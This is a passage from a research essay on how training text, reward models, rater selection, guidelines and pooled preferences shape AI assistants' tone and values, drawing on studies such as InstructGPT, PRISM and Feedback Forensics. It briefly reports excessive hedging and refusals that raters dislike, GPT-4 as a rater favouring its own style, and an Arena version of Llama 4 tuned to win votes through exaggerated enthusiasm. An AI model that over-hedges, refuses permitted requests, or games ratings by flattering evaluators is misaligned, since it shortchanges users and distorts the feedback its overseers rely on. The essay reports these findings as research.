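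An experiment on English genres was less conclusive. In *Experiences Build Characters*, Wang, Zhuang and Liu (2026) trained eleven versions of Llama-3-8B further, each on a different mixture of text, such as legal opinions, novels or programming forums, and then gave them a Big Five questionnaire. On a five-point scale for extraversion, all eleven scored between 2.91 and 3.16, lower than the original model's 3.33. Because novels and legal opinions had the same effect, the cause is more likely to be the extra training itself, or an original score that happened to be high, than the genre. All the scores were also close to the middle of the scale, where models' answers are least informative.

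Wang and colleagues argue that commands in the text, such as "Fix the syntax error", make a model more extraverted. But the mathematical mixture had nearly twice as many commands as any other, and the model trained on it scored only 2.99 for extraversion.

Training text that changes a model's style may do little to change its outlook or moral reasoning. *Chronologic* (2026), a test of how well models represent the past, cautions that training on nineteenth-century text does not necessarily give a model a coherent nineteenth-century outlook. When told to write something from 1884, GPT-6 usually gets within four years of the right style, but it tends to exaggerate, with misplaced "thees" and "thous" and women who are too pious. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) found a similar limit in moral reasoning. When models answered in six languages, their judgments changed with the language, and so did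 the training documents most closely related to their answers, but the reasoning was mainly utilitarian in five of the six. Manners could behave differently from morals, but these results make it doubtful that adding Hindi text would by itself give an assistant a Hindi speaker's idea of a good impression.

To settle the matter, researchers would need to train otherwise similar models on different mixtures of languages and have people rate their replies. *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) used suitable mixtures, raising English from 20% to 60% of the text while keeping the amount of every other language almost constant. Increasing the English share ordinarily takes text away from the other languages, so researchers could not tell which change had affected the tone.

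### "Freedom" and "Love"

The best evidence that a model's early training has lasting effects comes from Christian and colleagues' study of ten leading reward models, six based on Llama and four on Gemma.

Christian and colleagues first used a reward model to score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This identified the highest- and lowest-scoring answers without any sampling. To check that the results did not depend on the wording, they then wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. Scoring the whole vocabulary 54 times would have taken a lot of compute, so for these versions they scored only nouns from a dictionary whose words experts had sorted into agency and communion.

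On questions about the best thing, the Llama-based models tended to rank agency words such as "success" and "skills" higher, while the Gemma-based models tended to rank communion words such as "friends" and "relationships" higher. On questions about the worst thing, both tendencies reversed. The reversal matters because a reward model that simply gave "success" a high score would have ranked it highly for both questions. The effect sizes were $d$ = 0.40 to 0.43, which Christian and colleagues call medium. If the rankings followed a bell curve, an average ranking from one family would be higher than about two thirds of those from the other.

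The Llama-based models lean toward agency only relative to the Gemma-based models, though. Among their ten highest-scoring answers, the Llama-based models still had more words about relationships (communion) than about achievement (agency), averaging 3.67 and 2.33 respectively, compared with five and zero for the Gemma-based models.

To find the source of the split, Christian and colleagues measured the probability that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B themselves, rather than reward models built on them, assigned to each noun as an answer. The same split appeared in the versions tuned to follow instructions and in those trained only to predict text, so it was present before any rater had compared two answers.

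They also compared the tuned models across their shared vocabulary of about 85,500 tokens. A simple ratio of probabilities would be misleading here. Suppose one model gives a meaningless string of characters a probability of one in a trillion and another gives it one in a billion. The ratio is 1,000, but neither model will ever write it. Christian and colleagues therefore weighted the difference by how likely the models are to use the token at all:

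$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}(p+q)\,(\ln q - \ln p)$$

where $p$ is Gemma's probability and $q$ is Llama's. The meaningless string scores almost zero. A word with a probability of 0.01 in Gemma and 0.40 in Llama scores about 0.76. On the question about the greatest thing, "Freedom" had the highest score of all, and "Love" came second from the bottom, just above a formatting mark. Across all 21 pairings of a Gemma model with a Llama model, "Freedom" scored higher than "Love", and the gap generally grew with the size of the models.

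### How much preference data it takes

One might expect preference data to remove such leanings, since it is meant to replace a model's habits with the raters' choices. Christian and colleagues tested this by training their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, with identical data and settings. In one pair of runs, they used about 77,000 preference pairs and saved a snapshot every 1,000 steps.

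The gap between the two models' rankings was widest at the start. As training went on, the Gemma-based model scored agency words like "choice" higher and "neighbors" lower, while the Llama-based model scored "families" and "marriages" higher. The rankings stabilized after about a third of the training, but a gap remained.

In runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, the quantity of data mattered more than its source. Mitigating the difference between Llama and Gemma took roughly 100,000 pairs. Another group's existing reward models still had a large gap after more than 630,000 pairs, but that group had used a method designed to preserve some of the underlying model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

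In an exploratory run, Christian and colleagues added Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which leaned toward communion even more than Gemma did. The gap between Qwen and Llama did not shrink during training, and training on the largest dataset did not close it.

### Why the starting model counts twice

If a developer builds the assistant and its reward model on language models from the same family, that family influences the result by two routes. Using the tuning formula given earlier, one can write the odds $O$ of a warm answer over a reserved one as

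$$\ln O_{\text{tuned}} = \ln O_{\text{start}} + \beta\,(\Delta_{\text{raters}} + \Delta_{\text{inherited}})$$

where $\Delta_{\text{raters}}$ is the scoring advantage that the reward model learned from raters, and $\Delta_{\text{inherited}}$ is the advantage left over from the model underneath it. The starting model's family affects both $O_{\text{start}}$ and $\Delta_{\text{inherited}}$.

Suppose model A starts with odds of 3 to 1 in favor of the warm answer and model B with odds of 1 to 3. The raters' preference doubles the odds. A reward model built on A doubles them again, and one built on B halves them.

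| | Odds and share of warm answers, model A | Odds and share of warm answers, model B |
|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 3 to 1 (75%) | 1 to 3 (25%) |
| Same reward for both, nothing inherited | 6 to 1 (86%) | 2 to 3 (40%) |
| Reward model built on the same model | 12 to 1 (92%) | 1 to 3 (25%) |
| Reward model built on the other model | 3 to 1 (75%) | 4 to 3 (57%) |

Under the same reward, both assistants become warmer but still differ widely. When each has a reward model from its own family, the raters' preference for warmth has no effect on B, because the inherited leaning cancels it. Swapping the reward models makes the two assistants more alike.

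Stronger optimization weakens the influence of the assistant's starting point and strengthens that of the reward model. If $\beta$ is five times as large, the shared reward multiplies the odds by 32 instead of 2, and the assistants give the warm answer 99% and 91% of the time, so their different starting points hardly matter. With reward models from their own families, A gives the warm answer almost every time, while B still gives it 25% of the time. A developer who optimizes hard can therefore override the assistant's old habits and still be following a standard that came partly from the reward model's training text. Christian and colleagues similarly say that the penalty that keeps a model near its starting point addresses only half the problem.

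### From values to manners

An assistant that ranks "Freedom" above "Love" may still be gentle and modest in conversation. Christian and colleagues measured what the models value, and they write that training on ratings works well on style and tone. Their results are therefore weaker evidence about manners than about values. Murthy and colleagues found that the starting model kept its influence on polite speech, which suggests that the training text affects manners too, although their starting models had already been through instruction tuning.

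One-word answers also leave out nearly everything that makes a reply warm or cold, though earlier work by some of the same researchers found similar patterns in answers of up to nine tokens. The controlled training runs used models of only two or three billion parameters. Model size is less of a concern for the leaning itself, which appeared in reward models of up to 27 billion parameters and Llama models of up to 70 billion.

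Llama and Gemma both come from American companies, Meta and Google, but they differed on the very dimensions psychologists use to judge impressions. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that English text carries a single standard. The companies must have chosen different text or trained on it differently, but neither their disclosures nor these experiments show what the difference is. Qwen's strong leaning toward communion could reflect Chinese culture, but Gemma leans the same way, and one family of models is not enough to separate a country's influence from a company's.

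The comparison also cannot detect a standard that the families share, because it measures how they differ. Llama and Gemma could differ on freedom and love and still have learned the same American idea of how a helpful person talks.

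## Who rates the answers, and whose instructions they follow

After a model picks up a manner from its training text, raters can change it. Americans were a small minority of the InstructGPT raters who gave their nationality, though one might expect them to have done most of the rating if an assistant's manner were simply American.

### The people in the rater pools

Ouyang and colleagues sent their roughly 40 raters a voluntary, anonymous survey, and 19 answered. The reported nationality percentages fit 18 people: four Filipinos (22%), four Bangladeshis (22%), three Americans (17%), and one each from Albania, Brazil, Canada, Colombia, India, Uruguay and Zimbabwe. About three quarters of the respondents were under 35, and 17 of the 19 had a university degree. About half the pool did not answer, and the survey counted people rather than ratings, so the three Americans could have supplied much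 more or much less than a sixth of the preference data.

An earlier OpenAI project, which trained models to summarize Reddit posts, had a larger share of American raters. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) report in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* that 45% of the 21 raters who answered a similar survey were American and 30% were Filipino.

Anthropic gave its early raters more freedom. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026), the company let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, although it ran a Slack channel for discussing hard cases. It chose them mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, and did not filter them by how often they agreed with others.

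A more recent disclosure comes from Nvidia. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) describe a public set of preference data from more than 6,400 raters in 77 countries and regions. That sounds very international, but different pools rated different kinds of request:

| Requests | Where the raters were (three largest shares) |
|---|---|
| General | United States 57.3%, Britain 16.9%, Canada 10.8% |
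| Science and math | United States 58.9%, Britain 17.0%, Canada 10.2% |
| Coding | United States 25.3%, India 19.9%, Egypt 15.4% |
| Languages other than English | China 12.9%, South Korea 7.1%, Taiwan 6.0% |

General requests in English, such as one for feedback on a bakery plan, went to a pool of raters, 85% of whom were in three English-speaking countries. The multilingual pool supplied only a fifth of the data.

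*Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) surveyed the public documentation for GPT, Claude, Gemini, Llama, Gemma and Qwen, and found little about how the companies select and train raters or what backgrounds those raters have. It also found that the companies had become less open about collecting human feedback. The nationalities of the people who rate today's leading assistants are therefore mostly unknown.

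### How a foreign rater can apply the company's standard

Fifteen of the 18 InstructGPT raters who gave a nationality were not American, but this seems to be only weak evidence against the charge that the assistant learned an American standard. The raters judged prompts that were at least 96% English, followed instructions written by researchers at an American company, and took their doubts to those researchers in a shared chat room. Ouyang and colleagues say they were aligning the model to "our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

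The researchers also chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Three of the four selection criteria measured candidates against the researchers' own judgment.

In one test, the researchers labeled prompts and answers for sensitive content, meaning anything likely to arouse strong negative feelings, such as toxic, sexual, judgmental or political remarks. They then measured how often each candidate's labels matched theirs. Societies differ in what they find judgmental or indecent. A Bangladeshi candidate who objected to a remark that the researchers considered harmless would have lost points, even if most Bangladeshis would have objected too.

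Another test asked candidates to rank several answers to a customer's prompt by overall quality. This was the test most likely to select for a taste in manners. Both agreement tests had a soft cutoff of 75%, and a simple calculation shows how much a difference in taste could matter. Suppose that a candidate with the researchers' tastes agrees with them on 85% of comparisons, and that a share $q$ of the comparisons come down to manner. A candidate with the opposite taste in manners agrees on only 15% of those, so the overall agreement is

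$$0.85(1-q) + 0.15q = 0.85 - 0.70q$$

This falls below 75% once $q$ exceeds one seventh. With these invented numbers, a candidate who preferred reserved answers could judge facts and relevance as well as anyone and still miss the cutoff if 15% of the comparisons depended on tone.

Candidates also wrote answers to sensitive prompts that called for tact. The researchers graded these answers from 1 to 7, with a soft cutoff of 6, so their idea of tact helped decide who passed. The people they selected rated the model's answers and also wrote the example answers it learned to imitate.

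The remaining criterion could have worked in the opposite direction, by bringing in knowledge that the researchers lacked. Candidates said for which topics and cultural groups they felt able to recognize sensitive speech. The researchers could not legally hire by demographic category, but they wanted a team that covered many groups. However, this criterion had no cutoff, and it concerned what offends people rather than what makes a good impression on them.

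None of these tests requires raters to give up their own standards. A Filipino rater can learn what a Californian employer considers a good answer without sharing that taste, just as Bou Malham and Saucier's comedian can impersonate a famous person without becoming one. In the summarization project, researchers taught raters this skill directly. For some practice comparisons, the researchers immediately told raters which summary they had preferred and why, and they kept the raters who worked fast enough and agreed with them often enough. On one set of comparisons, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues introduced these procedures because raters in an earlier project had liked summaries that its researchers considered poor. Yet leaving out the raters who agreed least with the researchers did not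 make the reward model more accurate.

### What the instructions cover

The instructions raters receive can change an assistant's manner, whatever the raters' nationality. Ouyang and colleagues told raters to reward epistemic humility, or willingness to admit uncertainty. They suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged even when a question had a clear answer. Some of the excessive hedging in later assistants may have a similar cause.

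The instructions for InstructGPT's final evaluation also reflect concern for users abroad, with reminders that "football" should not mean American football and that "the president" is not necessarily the American one. These are points of fact. The instructions contained much less about manners, beyond treating people with kindness, respect and consideration. In borderline cases, raters were to ask themselves which answer they would rather receive from a customer assistant. That question invites a personal preference, but only about how someone in a customer service job should behave.

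Nvidia's guidelines are less specific about manner. Raters scored correctness, clarity, complexity of language, length and overall helpfulness, with no separate scale for warmth or modesty. The helpfulness score was meant to include any other quality that mattered, so a rater's own taste could still affect it. Who the raters are matters more when the instructions don't cover manner.

In other respects the guidelines assume an English-speaking world. A reply to a Chinese prompt loses four points for clarity if it is in Japanese but only two if it is in English, on the grounds that raters can reasonably assume the user is fluent in English. Raters also had to explain their preferences in English, even when the conversation was in another language.

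A developer can also remove unusual tastes after the rating is finished. Three to five people rated each of Nvidia's comparisons on a scale from −3 (the first answer is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), with no zero. Wang and colleagues kept the three ratings that agreed most. Suppose the first answer is the reserved reply to the bakery owner, the second is the encouraging one, and five raters give 2, 2, 1, −1 and −2. The average of all five is 0.4, which rounds to a tie, and Wang and colleagues did not train their reward models on ties. But the three closest ratings, 2, 2 and 1, average 1.67, which rounds to 2. The filter has turned a three-to-two split into a clear preference for encouragement. This is a sensible way to remove careless ratings, but it can also remove careful ratings that reflect a minority's taste.

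Even the contractor that manages the raters may affect the results. Scale AI's raters, who judged general requests, mostly called one answer "better", while the multilingual raters, who worked for a company called Translated, more often rated the two answers as nearly tied. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained its raters to give stronger judgments, or that the multilingual prompts were easier, so the answers differed less. Culture could also play a part, since nearly half the multilingual data was in Chinese, Korean or Japanese, and East Asians tend to avoid the ends of rating scales. Which explanation is right is unclear from the data, because the contractor, the prompts and the languages all differed between the two groups.

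### Whether screening made a difference

Ouyang and colleagues have some evidence that other people share their raters' preferences. They hired a second group from the same contractors without the screening tests, and this group preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often as the original raters did. They also divided the original raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the choices of raters in the four training groups 72.4% of the time and the choices of raters in the fifth group 69.6% of the time.

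Neither result provides much evidence about manners. GPT-3 often failed to follow the instruction at all, so people with very different tastes could agree that InstructGPT was better. Everyone in the five groups had passed the screening, so comparing the groups could not show whether the screening had excluded people who prefer reserved answers. A better test would have screened and unscreened raters compare answers that give the same advice in different tones.

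It would also help to vary raters' nationality and their instructions separately. Suppose that, without guidelines, 70% of American raters and 50% of Filipino raters prefer the encouraging reply, and that with a company's guidelines the figures are 72% and 68%. In this hypothetical case, the guidelines have shrunk the gap from 20 points to 4. Such an experiment would show how much hiring abroad can change an assistant's manner when the instructions stay the same. Ouyang and colleagues called for more study of how instructions affect ratings.

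### Ratings without guidelines

Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 English speakers born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* and gave them no guidelines about what makes a good answer. In late 2023 the participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models on subjects they chose themselves. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

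Kirk and colleagues ranked the models by imagining a person who moves from model to model, more readily toward those that win more comparisons. A model's score is the share of time the person spends there in the long run. With only two models, if A beats B in 60% of comparisons, the person moves from B to A with probability 0.6 and from A to B with probability 0.4, and so spends 60% of the time at A.

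The models' ranking depended on who was rating them and on the subject of conversation. Compared with their overall positions, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among participants in the United States, the smallest Llama model fell seven in Asia, and a small model from the French company Mistral rose seven in Africa. Some of these regional shifts could be chance, because even random groups of 100 participants disagreed about which of the top ten models was best. Claude 2 did well when participants could talk about anything and worse when Kirk and colleagues asked them to discuss something controversial.

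Kirk and colleagues then asked what would happen if a small group chose one model for everybody. They drew groups from their American sample, let each group pick the model it rated highest, and measured how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to choose poorly. Groups of 100 men chose worse for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 Americans did. Groups of 100 white people chose models that raised average satisfaction compared with the representative groups' choices, but lowered it for people who were not white.

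No choice would have suited everyone. Americans shown answers from four models preferred the most popular model's answer only 45% of the time.

PRISM is good evidence that the choice of raters matters, but weaker evidence about manners. Participants judged content and manner together, and the models had to answer in 50 words or fewer, which left little room for compliments and apologies. Everyone spoke English, and the sample was still disproportionately white, Western and educated. People who would rather use an assistant in Bengali or Tagalog might disagree even more.

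### When the rater is a model

When a language model replaces human raters, their nationality no longer matters, but the ratings still reflect a particular standard. OpenAI's GPT-4 rated the answers in UltraFeedback, the preference data that made assistants more informative in Murthy and colleagues' experiment. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to rate its own answers higher, along with those of models trained to answer in a similar way. A developer in Seoul or Paris who uses such ratings could therefore give an assistant GPT-4's manner without hiring any American raters. GPT-4's bias also affects every comparison, whereas a pool of human raters includes some who disagree.

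A developer can also write down principles for the model to apply when it rates answers, a method Anthropic introduced as Constitutional AI. Coyne points out that the people who choose the principles impose their own preferences, but the model interprets those principles in each case, drawing on the enormous body of text it was first trained on.

This division matters for written descriptions of character, such as Anthropic's constitution for Claude and OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. Anyone can read and object to such a document, unlike the unwritten tastes of 40 contractors. Few cultures would object to a requirement for warmth and respect, but they may disagree about which sentences count as warm or respectful, as D'Andrade's point about values suggests. If the document does not say whose view to follow, the rating depends on the rating model's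 habits. A developer could reduce this ambiguity by adding examples that people in different countries have written and checked.

In a variation called Collective Constitutional AI, a group of people outside the company, selected to be representative, chooses the principles. In another, Inverse Constitutional AI, a model infers the principles from choices people have already made, which could at least show what standard a set of ratings reflects.

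### What raters are for

Whether a company should hire people who agree with its researchers depends on what it wants from them. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for, they can provide evidence about something the designers do not know, or they can have authority to decide how the assistant should behave. The evidence can concern either facts or a community's preferences, and each purpose calls for different people:

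| Purpose | Whom to hire | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | People who judge as the designers would | As error |
| Evidence about facts | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that someone is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's preferences | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | As real variation to record |
| Authority | A random, representative sample of the public | As a dispute to settle fairly |

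Stiennon and colleagues wanted raters to extend the researchers' own judgment. They defined a good summary as one that was good "according to our judgments" and hired raters because they could not make all the comparisons themselves. Given that aim, it is right to test raters for agreement with the researchers, and it is not a flaw if the pool resembles the designers. Coyne puts InstructGPT in the same category but notes that one of its criteria fits badly. There is little point in hiring people for their knowledge of what offends different groups and then rejecting those who disagree with the researchers about what is offensive.

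Anthropic's early project treated raters more as a source of evidence than as an authority, so it valued variety and did not require agreement. It is much harder to claim that raters have authority. Coyne compares raters who do to a small legislature, whose members can bind the company because they represent the public and the company has agreed to accept their decisions. Forty contractors chosen by their employer meet neither condition.

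Coyne argues that designers should mostly decide an assistant's tone, because there is no correct answer to whether it should sound excited or neutral, the company has an interest in how its product speaks, and outsiders have no standing to overrule the company. But Coyne also says that whether a tone is culturally appropriate depends on what a community believes, so raters should supply evidence of the community's standards.

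These two recommendations can apply to the same sentence. A company may be entitled to make its assistant exuberant, but people in Osaka may still find it impolite. Coyne's framework can combine the recommendations, because designers can want their assistant to follow a community's standard. They would still decide the tone, but they would need raters who know how people in Osaka receive it, and could not dismiss those raters for disagreeing with a researcher in San Francisco. If the designers want the same house style everywhere, they can keep screening raters for agreement, but then they should not present an international pool of raters as proof of an international standard. Coyne warns that a company can appear to share responsibility with its raters while keeping nearly all the control.

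The philosophers González Barman, Lohse and de Regt, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?*, argue for varied pools of raters because people in different social positions notice different things. Their example is primatology, where researchers overlooked the active role of female primates until more women entered the field. They add that individual raters don't need to be balanced, because combining people with definite and opposing views can produce a balanced result. Similarly, one rater might notice that an encouraging reply makes the missing rent sound trivial, and another that a reserved reply sounds as if the adviser doesn't care.

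Whether the assistant benefits from a varied pool of raters depends on how the developer combines their ratings. An ordinary reward model would still favor the larger group's taste, so a varied pool helps most when the developer also records who preferred what and why.

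## Which manners preference data rewards

Companies publish little about their raters, but several large collections of raters' choices are public, so researchers can check which manners raters tend to favor. Raters can favor a manner, such as sounding confident, even when nobody asked them about it.

### Scoring a trait

Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Forensics*, measured how closely raters' choices follow 40 traits, such as being more polite or making more confident statements. They started from pairs of answers to the same prompt, together with the rater's choice. For each pair and each trait, an AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, picked the answer that showed more of the trait or judged that the trait did not separate them. The score for a trait, which they call its strength, is

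$$\text{strength} = \kappa \times \text{relevance}, \qquad \kappa = \frac{p - 0.5}{1 - 0.5} = 2p - 1$$

Relevance is the share of pairs in which one answer shows more of the trait, and $p$ is the share of those pairs in which the rater chose that answer. Cohen's kappa ($\kappa$) measures agreement beyond chance. It is 0 for a rater who chooses that answer half the time, as a coin flip would, 1 for a rater who always chooses it, and −1 for one who never does.

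Chatbot Arena is a public website that ranks models by users' votes between two answers. In 43% of pairs, one answer was more confident than the other, and voters chose the more confident one in about 61.5% of those. For confidence, $\kappa$ is therefore 0.23 and the strength is 0.23 × 0.43, or about 0.10.

Multiplying by relevance keeps rare traits from dominating the results. When one Arena answer was more offensive than the other, voters mostly chose the offensive one ($\kappa$ = 0.74), but this happened in only 70 of 10,000 comparisons, so the strength is 0.005. A low strength can therefore mean that raters don't care about a trait or that they rarely saw two answers that differed in it.

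### What three groups of raters chose

Findeis and colleagues analyzed 10,000 English-language Arena conversations from the summer of 2024. They also analyzed PRISM, whose raters were born in 75 countries, and MultiPref, a set of 10,000 comparisons, each rated by two experts, two non-experts and an AI model. The table gives the strength of several traits and, in brackets, roughly how often raters chose the answer with more of the trait when the two answers differed. The MultiPref figures cover only the human raters.

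| The answer that … | Chatbot Arena | MultiPref | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| makes more confident statements | 0.10 (62%) | 0.06 (65%) | 0.10 (61%) |
| admits limits or uncertainty more | −0.05 (41%) | 0.01 (53%) | −0.01 (48%) |
| is more polite | 0.01 (51%) | 0.14 (71%) | 0.15 (63%) |
| uses more casual language | 0.02 (60%) | 0.01 (60%) | −0.05 (35%) |
| has a friendlier tone | 0.02 (53%) | 0.12 (71%) | 0.09 (62%) |
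| is more enthusiastic | 0.03 (59%) | 0.09 (73%) | 0.02 (56%) |
| compliments the prompt more | 0.02 (57%) | 0.06 (74%) | 0.01 (58%) |
| is wordier | 0.16 (58%) | 0.34 (68%) | 0.26 (64%) |

Arena voters and the raters in PRISM and MultiPref all favored confident answers. Arena voters also tended to reject answers that admitted limits, but they hardly cared about politeness. PRISM's raters preferred more polite and less casual answers. When one answer was more enthusiastic or complimentary, MultiPref's raters chose it nearly three times out of four, so they come closest to endorsing the encouraging reply to the bakery owner.

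Tone mattered less than length in every collection. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) similarly reports that the answers people chose were slightly more often joyful or loving than those they rejected, but that sentiment and politeness each had limited influence on the choice.

The preference for courtesy in PRISM could come from its more international raters or from the subjects they discussed. The conversations were mostly about values and controversial subjects, on which people may want more tact than when they ask for a recipe or code. The models were also older and had to keep their answers short. These figures pool raters from all countries, so they cannot separate the effect of the raters from the effect of the subject.

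### Confidence, correctness and disclaimers

These scores are correlations. In the Arena data, the answers that Gemini labeled more confident also tended to be the ones it labeled more factually correct, better structured and longer. A voter who cared only about correctness would therefore appear to like confidence. Similarly, an answer may admit its limits because it is refusing to help, and Arena voters chose the answer that refused more only about one time in eight.

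Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, come closer to separating modesty from unhelpfulness. They compared PRISM ratings of different answers to the same prompt, adjusting for which model wrote each answer and for a dozen features of the text. On the 100-point scale, a typical increase (one standard deviation) in refusals and "as an AI" disclaimers went with a rating about 2 points lower. The same increase in phrases of caution made almost no difference (0.05 points), while the same increase in length added 5.6 points. So PRISM's raters seem to have disliked being refused more than being given caveats. This may also help explain why Arena voters voted against answers that admitted limits, although nobody has made the same adjustments to the Arena data.

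The labels are another source of doubt. For *Feedback Forensics*, two of the researchers labeled 101 pairs of answers by hand. Even when both thought that two answers differed in confidence, they agreed on which was more confident only 67% of the time. In a separate comparison of models, Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as more polite than GPT-4o's, with a strength of 0.47. When Findeis and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 label the same answers, the strength was −0.22, meaning that it labeled Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers as less polite. The two AI labelers agreed much better on most other traits. Still, "more polite" in the table means more polite according to Gemini, and an AI labeler's idea of courtesy is also a product of its training.

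The Arena sample contains only English conversations, and PRISM is almost entirely in English. The votes therefore cannot show whether people writing in Japanese or Chinese, whose norms of modesty often differ, would also favor the more confident answer.

### Experts, non-experts and AI raters

Two experts, two non-experts and an AI rater, GPT-4 Turbo, judged every comparison in MultiPref, so their preferences can be compared. All of them rewarded much the same traits, but some did so more strongly. The strength of the preference for wordiness was 0.30 and 0.32 in the two sets of expert ratings, 0.37 in both non-expert sets, and 0.38 for GPT-4 Turbo. For formal language, it was about 0.10 for experts, 0.12 for non-experts and 0.17 for GPT-4 Turbo.

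Findeis and colleagues suggest that non-experts, and AI raters even more so, may follow simpler rules of thumb than experts, who will sometimes choose the shorter answer when they notice a mistake in the longer one. If so, a developer who replaces human raters with a model will get roughly the same preferences in exaggerated form. The differences are small, though, and MultiPref included only one AI rater, which is now old.

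### How pooling turns a majority into a habit

When ratings are pooled and optimization is strong, even a mild preference of 60 to 40 can make an assistant behave the same way nearly all the time.

Suppose that 60% of raters like confident answers and choose them over reserved ones 80% of the time, while the other 40% have the opposite taste and choose the confident answer 20% of the time. Across all the raters, the confident answer wins

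$$0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 0.56$$

or 56% of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry rule, a reward model that fits this rate gives the confident answer a score higher by

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{0.56}{0.44} \approx 0.24$$

Optimization multiplies the odds of the confident answer by $\exp(\beta \times 0.24)$. If the assistant started with even odds, the result depends on $\beta$:

| Strength of optimization, $\beta$ | Share of confident answers |
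|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 77% |
| 10 | 92% |
| 20 | 99% |

At $\beta$ = 1, the assistant gives each answer as often as the raters choose it. At $\beta$ = 10, it gives the confident answer 92% of the time, although 40% of the raters usually prefer the other one.

Before optimization, everyone gets the answer they prefer half the time. At $\beta$ = 10, the majority get it 75% of the time, and the minority, who like reserved answers, get it 25% of the time. The average across everyone rises only from 50% to 55%. A company that tracks average satisfaction would see a modest improvement and could easily miss that the minority were worse off.

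In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) uses a similar split, between people who want direct answers and people who want caveats, to argue against pooling preferences, and compares a pooled standard to a single shoe size that fits nobody well. In the arithmetic above, however, the pooled standard suits the majority quite well. A compromise is likely only if the model can write an answer in between, such as a confident one with a single caveat, and both groups rate it highly.

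Real reward models are more complicated than this because they can learn that caveats suit medical questions and confidence suits spelling questions, so they need not follow the majority's taste on every question. But if two people in different countries type the same question in English, the reward model will give any particular answer the same score for both, whatever manner each of them wants.

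### Answers that raters never see

This assumes that raters were shown a reserved answer they could choose. The answers they compare often come from models that already share a manner, which limits what raters can teach the next model.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied this problem for values. They surveyed nationally representative samples totaling 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests in a local language and chose among four answers to each. One was an ordinary answer from Llama 3.3 70B, and the researchers had selected the other three to express different values. Some contrasted secular with traditional values, and others contrasted self-expression with survival, meaning a concern for economic and physical security. For example, an answer to a user struggling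 with a loss can speak of the support of the person's faith or say that healing takes time.

People's choices varied widely within every country. Zhang and colleagues then gave the same requests to 21 models. In English, the models' answers were almost all on the secular and self-expressive side, and only 41% of people's preferences fell within the range the models covered.

That directly affects preference data. When the researchers drew four answers independently, as developers usually do, only 15% of the sets contained a traditional answer, and 30% contained one favoring survival values. They then asked the model to write all four together, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage rose to 60% for traditional values and 53% for survival values.

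They also tested whether covering a wider range of values in the candidate answers changes what a model can learn. They took PRISM's prompts and had GPT-4o stand in for a rater who consistently preferred one kind of value, so the rater's preference stayed fixed while the candidate sets varied. Even with this consistent rater, training on PRISM's original answers, which came from 21 models, barely moved a model toward the preferred value. When the sets instead contained deliberately varied answers from a single model, the fine-tuned models beat the original models in about 70 to 90% of comparisons.

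Zhang and colleagues measured values, so extending their result to manner is an inference. The statistical reasoning carries over, though. If each answer has an independent chance $q$ of being reserved, a set of four contains at least one reserved answer with probability

$$1 - (1-q)^4$$

With $q$ = 4%, this is about 15%. If an assistant writes one reserved answer in 25, raters would have no reserved option in about 85% of sets, even if every rater would have chosen one.

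How uniform models are in manner depends on the trait. The relevance figures in *Feedback Forensics*, which show how often two answers differ in a trait, give some idea. In PRISM, one answer was politer than the other in 58% of pairs, so raters had plenty of chances to reward courtesy. One answer was more enthusiastic in only 16% of pairs and more complimentary in 7%. Relevance counts only differences between the two answers, so both may be far more confident than a Japanese reader would like even when one is less confident than the other.

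Developers could adapt the instruction to ask for four replies that give the same advice in different manners. Raters would then regularly see a reserved reply. But a model's version of a reserved reply might be a caricature, so people from the cultures in question would need to check it or write some of the examples.

### Two cases of excess

Meta released the open model Llama 4 Maverick on April 5, 2025. Around the same time, an experimental version of it was competing for votes on Chatbot Arena. Findeis and colleagues compared the two on the same prompts. The Arena version was more enthusiastic, with a strength of 0.95 out of a possible 1. A score that high means the two answers differed in enthusiasm in at least 95% of pairs, and the Arena version was the more enthusiastic in at least 97% of those. It was also wordier (0.97), used more bold and italics (0.96), and was less formal (−0.37).

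Arena voters had shown only a slight preference for enthusiasm, 0.03 in the 2024 data. A version built to win votes could still end up this exuberant if its training exaggerated small preferences, as in the pooled ratings example. This is a guess, because the comparison shows how the two versions behaved, not how Meta trained them. The Arena's operators have introduced ways to adjust its rankings for formatting and sentiment, which reduce the reward for exuberance.

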